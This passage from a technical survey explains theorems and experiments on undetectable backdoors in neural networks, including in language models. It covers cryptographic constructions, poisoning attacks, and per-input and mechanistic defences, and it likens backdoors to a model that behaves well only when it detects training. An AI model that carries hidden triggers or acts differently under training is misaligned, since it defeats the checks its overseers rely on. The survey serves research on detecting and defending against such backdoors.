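The black-box theorem applies to any model. Like much of cryptography, it assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Without the key, an efficient inspector cannot find even one input on which the backdoored model and the original give different answers, so accuracy tests cannot reveal the backdoor. Even someone who has seen many triggered inputs cannot make a new one. Goldwasser and colleagues also showed that such a backdoor can survive further training. However, the theorem does not rule out detection by static analysis, because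 an inspector who reads the weights may be able to see the backdoor.

The white-box theorems cover much simpler networks, with one hidden layer whose random weights do not change during training. The hidden neurons use either a cosine function or ReLU. Even an inspector who has all the weights and the training data cannot detect the backdoor. The proof for cosine networks assumes that certain problems about finding short vectors in high-dimensional grids, called lattices, are hard. Cryptographers rely on similar problems for encryption that should withstand quantum computers. The proof for ReLU networks assumes that a statistical problem called sparse PCA is hard.

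Anyone who sees a single triggered input next to the original can work out how to trigger these white-box backdoors on other inputs. The black-box backdoor does not have this weakness.

### Two distributions that no efficient test can separate

Sparse PCA is the problem of deciding whether a cloud of points in a high-dimensional space is equally wide in every direction or slightly wider along one hidden direction that involves only a few of the dimensions. When the extra width is small enough, no known efficient method can reliably tell the two cases apart.

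In the ReLU networks, the random weights of a clean model follow the first distribution and those of a backdoored model follow the second. Suppose an efficient inspector could tell the two kinds of model apart. Anyone with points from an unknown one of these distributions could then use them as the network's random weights, train the rest of the network normally and have the inspector classify the model, which would identify the distribution. Every step is efficient, so this would solve sparse PCA efficiently. If sparse PCA is hard, no such inspector can exist.

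The argument for the cosine networks has the same form. It also rules out efficient trigger recovery. Khilar points out that an inspector who recovered a trigger could test it and detect the backdoor. The theorems assume that the underlying problem has no efficient solution. Finding one would remove the guarantee, though it might not immediately provide a practical detector.

### Pretrained image networks

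The white-box proofs need a known distribution of clean weights to compare with the backdoored ones. Pretrained networks don't have one, so Choudhary and colleagues made one by adding a little random noise to a pretrained classifier. If the classifier is confident enough, the noise changes none of its answers. The noisy version therefore has no backdoor, and they argue that a sound detector should accept it.

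They proved that, if sparse PCA is hard, no efficient inspector can reliably tell this noisy version from a backdoored one, even by reading every weight. The result applies to convolutional networks and vision transformers. The inspector's advantage over random guessing goes to zero as the layers get wider, though the proof does not show that it becomes negligible in the strict sense.

The choice of reference limits how far the theorem applies in practice. A buyer who has the original weights can still see that someone changed the model, and could reject any change without a good explanation. The theorem shows only that the buyer cannot tell whether the change was harmless noise or a backdoor.

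On CIFAR-10, the backdoors had attack success rates between 93.5% and 99.6%, and clean accuracy fell by between 1.5 and about 8 percentage points. Neural Cleanse, FeatureRE and UNICORN had an average advantage of 0.12 across nine combinations of architecture and dataset. The larger accuracy losses could make a backdoor detectable despite the proof. If the noisy reference gives the same answers as the original, measuring accuracy would distinguish it from a backdoored model that had lost eight points. The theorem doesn't rule this out for a network of any particular size, because it only describes what happens as the layers get wider.

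### Inspectors with unlimited computing power

Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) showed in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that a backdoor can be nearly undetectable even to an inspector with unlimited computing power. The clean and backdoored models have almost the same distribution, as measured by total variation distance, which is the largest advantage any inspector could have in telling them apart.

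The networks can have many layers, but the first layer must be a fixed random matrix that compresses n input numbers to m. The later layers must neither magnify nor shrink differences too much, and the inputs must be whole numbers in a limited range, such as pixel values. The largest possible advantage is then roughly √(m/n), ignoring constants and a logarithmic factor. Compressing 10,000 numbers to 100 would give an advantage of about 0.1, and compressing a million to 100 about 0.01. An efficient test can come close to this limit, so the advantage is small but not negligible in the strict sense.

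The backdoor also differs from the others in this field in that it lets its owner make a large change to any input while barely changing the output. In a demonstration with pictures of clothes, the network's outputs for a picture of an ankle boot and an altered copy were much closer than its outputs for pictures of two different boots. The owner cannot use this backdoor to make the network classify an arbitrary picture as a chosen class.

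With unlimited time, an inspector could find the secret change by trying every possibility. But clean networks of this type also have such changes, so finding one does not prove that anyone planted it. The owner already has one and doesn't need to search for it, which no efficient algorithm could do successfully under standard cryptographic assumptions.

Bogdanov and colleagues also point out a weakness in the lattice-based backdoor from 2022. Someone without the key can efficiently find input changes that work better than the ones the key provides. The backdoor is still undetectable, but it gives its owner no advantage over others.

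Choudhary and colleagues describe a result for language models, by Kalavasis and colleagues, that depends on indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of scrambling a program so that nobody can efficiently tell which of two equivalent programs it came from. The technique remains impractical, and Bogdanov and colleagues note that even the clean models in this result must contain scrambled programs. None of these theorems shows that a backdoor in an ordinary fine-tuned chatbot would be undetectable.

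### Which attackers the theorems cover

The theorems assume that the attacker has more control than someone who only adds examples to a training set.

| Result | Networks | Inspector it defeats | What the attacker controls |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, black-box | any | efficient, sees only outputs | finished model |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, white-box | one hidden layer with random weights | efficient, sees every weight | random numbers used in training |
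| Choudhary and colleagues | pretrained image classifiers | efficient, sees every weight | finished weights |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | deep networks with a fixed random first layer | any, sees every weight | random numbers for the first layer |

Khilar makes the same point about the white-box results, which all assume the attacker constructs the weights. A company that supplies a finished model can do this, but someone who can only put poisoned pages on the web and wait for a developer to train on them can't.

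The theorems hold against a malicious supplier, which is why Petrowitsch and colleagues conclude that no detector can be complete and that detectors can be compared only on a given class of backdoors. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest two defences that do not require detection. The supplier could prove that it followed the agreed training procedure, but the proof would have to cover the random numbers as well as the data and the code. Alternatively, the buyer could average the model's output over several slightly noisy copies of each input. This blocks triggers much smaller than the noise, but larger triggers could get past it, and more noise makes the model less accurate.

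### Backdoors that come from poisoned data

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) describes a different limit on attackers who can only poison the data. In the attacks it covers, the hidden rule that decides whether an input contains the trigger affects training only through the labels or answers attached to the examples. If the training works, the finished model's backdoor activates only on triggered inputs, so the model has learned the rule from examples. A defender with the same number of labelled examples could run the same training to learn it too.

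Let ε₁ be the share of triggered inputs on which the backdoor fails, and ε₀ the share of other inputs on which it fires by mistake. Then, if the training succeeds, the defender's copy of the rule satisfies

error ≤ ε₁ × (share of inputs with the trigger) + ε₀ × (share without it)

For example, if ε₁ is 5%, ε₀ is 1% and half the inputs have the trigger, the copy is wrong on at most 3% of inputs. So an attacker can install a rule by poisoning only if the rule is easy enough to learn, and a defender with enough examples can then reconstruct it.

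Kaneko tested this on four language models with seven to nine billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. The simple secret rule depended on the number in a single position, and the complicated one on a secret weighted combination of all 16. With 10,000 triggered examples, the backdoored models followed the simple rule with 86% to 94% accuracy on new inputs, and the defender's copies reached 85% to 93%. On the complicated rule, both the backdoored models and the defender's copies scored about 50%, no better than guessing. The backdoored models had memorised many of their training examples but had not learned the rule.

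The result also held for three published attacks that use sentence structure, writing style or patterns of words as the trigger. The attackers' accuracy averaged between 79% and 90%, and the defenders' between 80% and 88%.

Static analysis is difficult here because the defender needs labelled examples of triggered inputs, and someone who has them already knows that there is a backdoor. In one experiment, Kaneko replaced these examples with inputs proposed by a trigger-inversion search and labelled by running the backdoored model. The backdoor fired only when every string in a set was present. With one or two strings, the defender needed no more examples than with perfect labels. With three to eight, the defender needed roughly three times as many, and with ten, usually failed to succeed within the limit of 10,000 examples. The search was also given the payload, which a real defender might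 not know.

Kaneko's theorem applies to reconstructing a trigger rule, not to detecting a backdoor, so it does not rule out a poisoned model whose weights are hard to tell from a clean model's. The theorem also does not cover attackers who use a secret key to choose the training inputs, or who control the weights or the random numbers. Khilar regards trigger recovery from weights as an empirical instance of Kaneko's argument.

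### Judging one input at a time

Inspecting a whole model can be hopeless, so *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) gives the defender an easier task. The defender receives a model and one input, and must decide whether that input is the trigger.

In the game, the attacker first chooses an ordinary yes-or-no function from some class. A trigger is then drawn at random, and the attacker chooses a backdoored function from the same class. The backdoored function must disagree with the original on the trigger, but on at most a fraction ε of all inputs. The defender sees either the original function with a random input or the backdoored function with its trigger. The trigger has to be random because an attacker who could choose it could hide the backdoor too easily.

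With unlimited computing power, the defender's best chance of winning is

max(½, 1 − Θ(d × ε))

where Θ hides a constant factor and d is the VC dimension of the class, a measure of its flexibility. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. For rules of the form "yes if x is above a cutoff", d is 1. Such rules can give a single number either answer, but they cannot give "yes" to the smaller of two numbers and "no" to the larger.

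The defence uses the suspect function to label random inputs, then learns a new function from them. If the backdoor affects far fewer than one input in d, where d is the VC dimension, the sample will probably miss it, and the new function should give the trigger the answer the suspect function gave before the backdoor was added. The defender repeats this several times and rejects the input if most of the new functions disagree with the suspect function. VC dimension generally grows with the size of a network, so for a large model this guarantee covers only extremely rare triggers.

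Christiano and colleagues proved that when the defender has limited computing power, any efficiently learnable class of functions is also efficiently defendable. The class of all reasonably small logic circuits is not efficiently defendable if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. Neural networks can compute anything these circuits can, so under the same assumptions no efficient defence of this kind works for all networks.

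With decision trees, defence can be much faster than learning. A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about an input, which lead to a leaf that holds the answer. If every combination of input bits is equally likely, an input has about a one-in-a-million chance of reaching any particular leaf that is 20 questions deep. In a tree with 1,000 leaves, at most about one input in 1,000 ends up that deep. But a backdoor that affects very few inputs usually needs a deep leaf for its trigger. The defender can therefore follow a suspect input through the tree and reject it if the path is unusually long, which takes no more time than using the tree once.

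Christiano and colleagues call the method a mechanistic defence because it examines how the model reached its answer. They are interested in such defences partly because they see backdoors as an analogy for a model that learns to behave well only when it detects that it is in training. A defence based on learning seems less promising against such a model, since a similar learning process would have produced the bad behaviour.

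The decision-tree method is hard to extend to other models. For logic formulas, a defender might look for gates that receive an unusual combination of inputs. Christiano and colleagues give an example where a backdoored formula differs from the original on a single input, yet every combination at every gate occurs with probability at least 1/8 on random inputs. The backdoor becomes visible only after someone rewrites the formula in an equivalent form.
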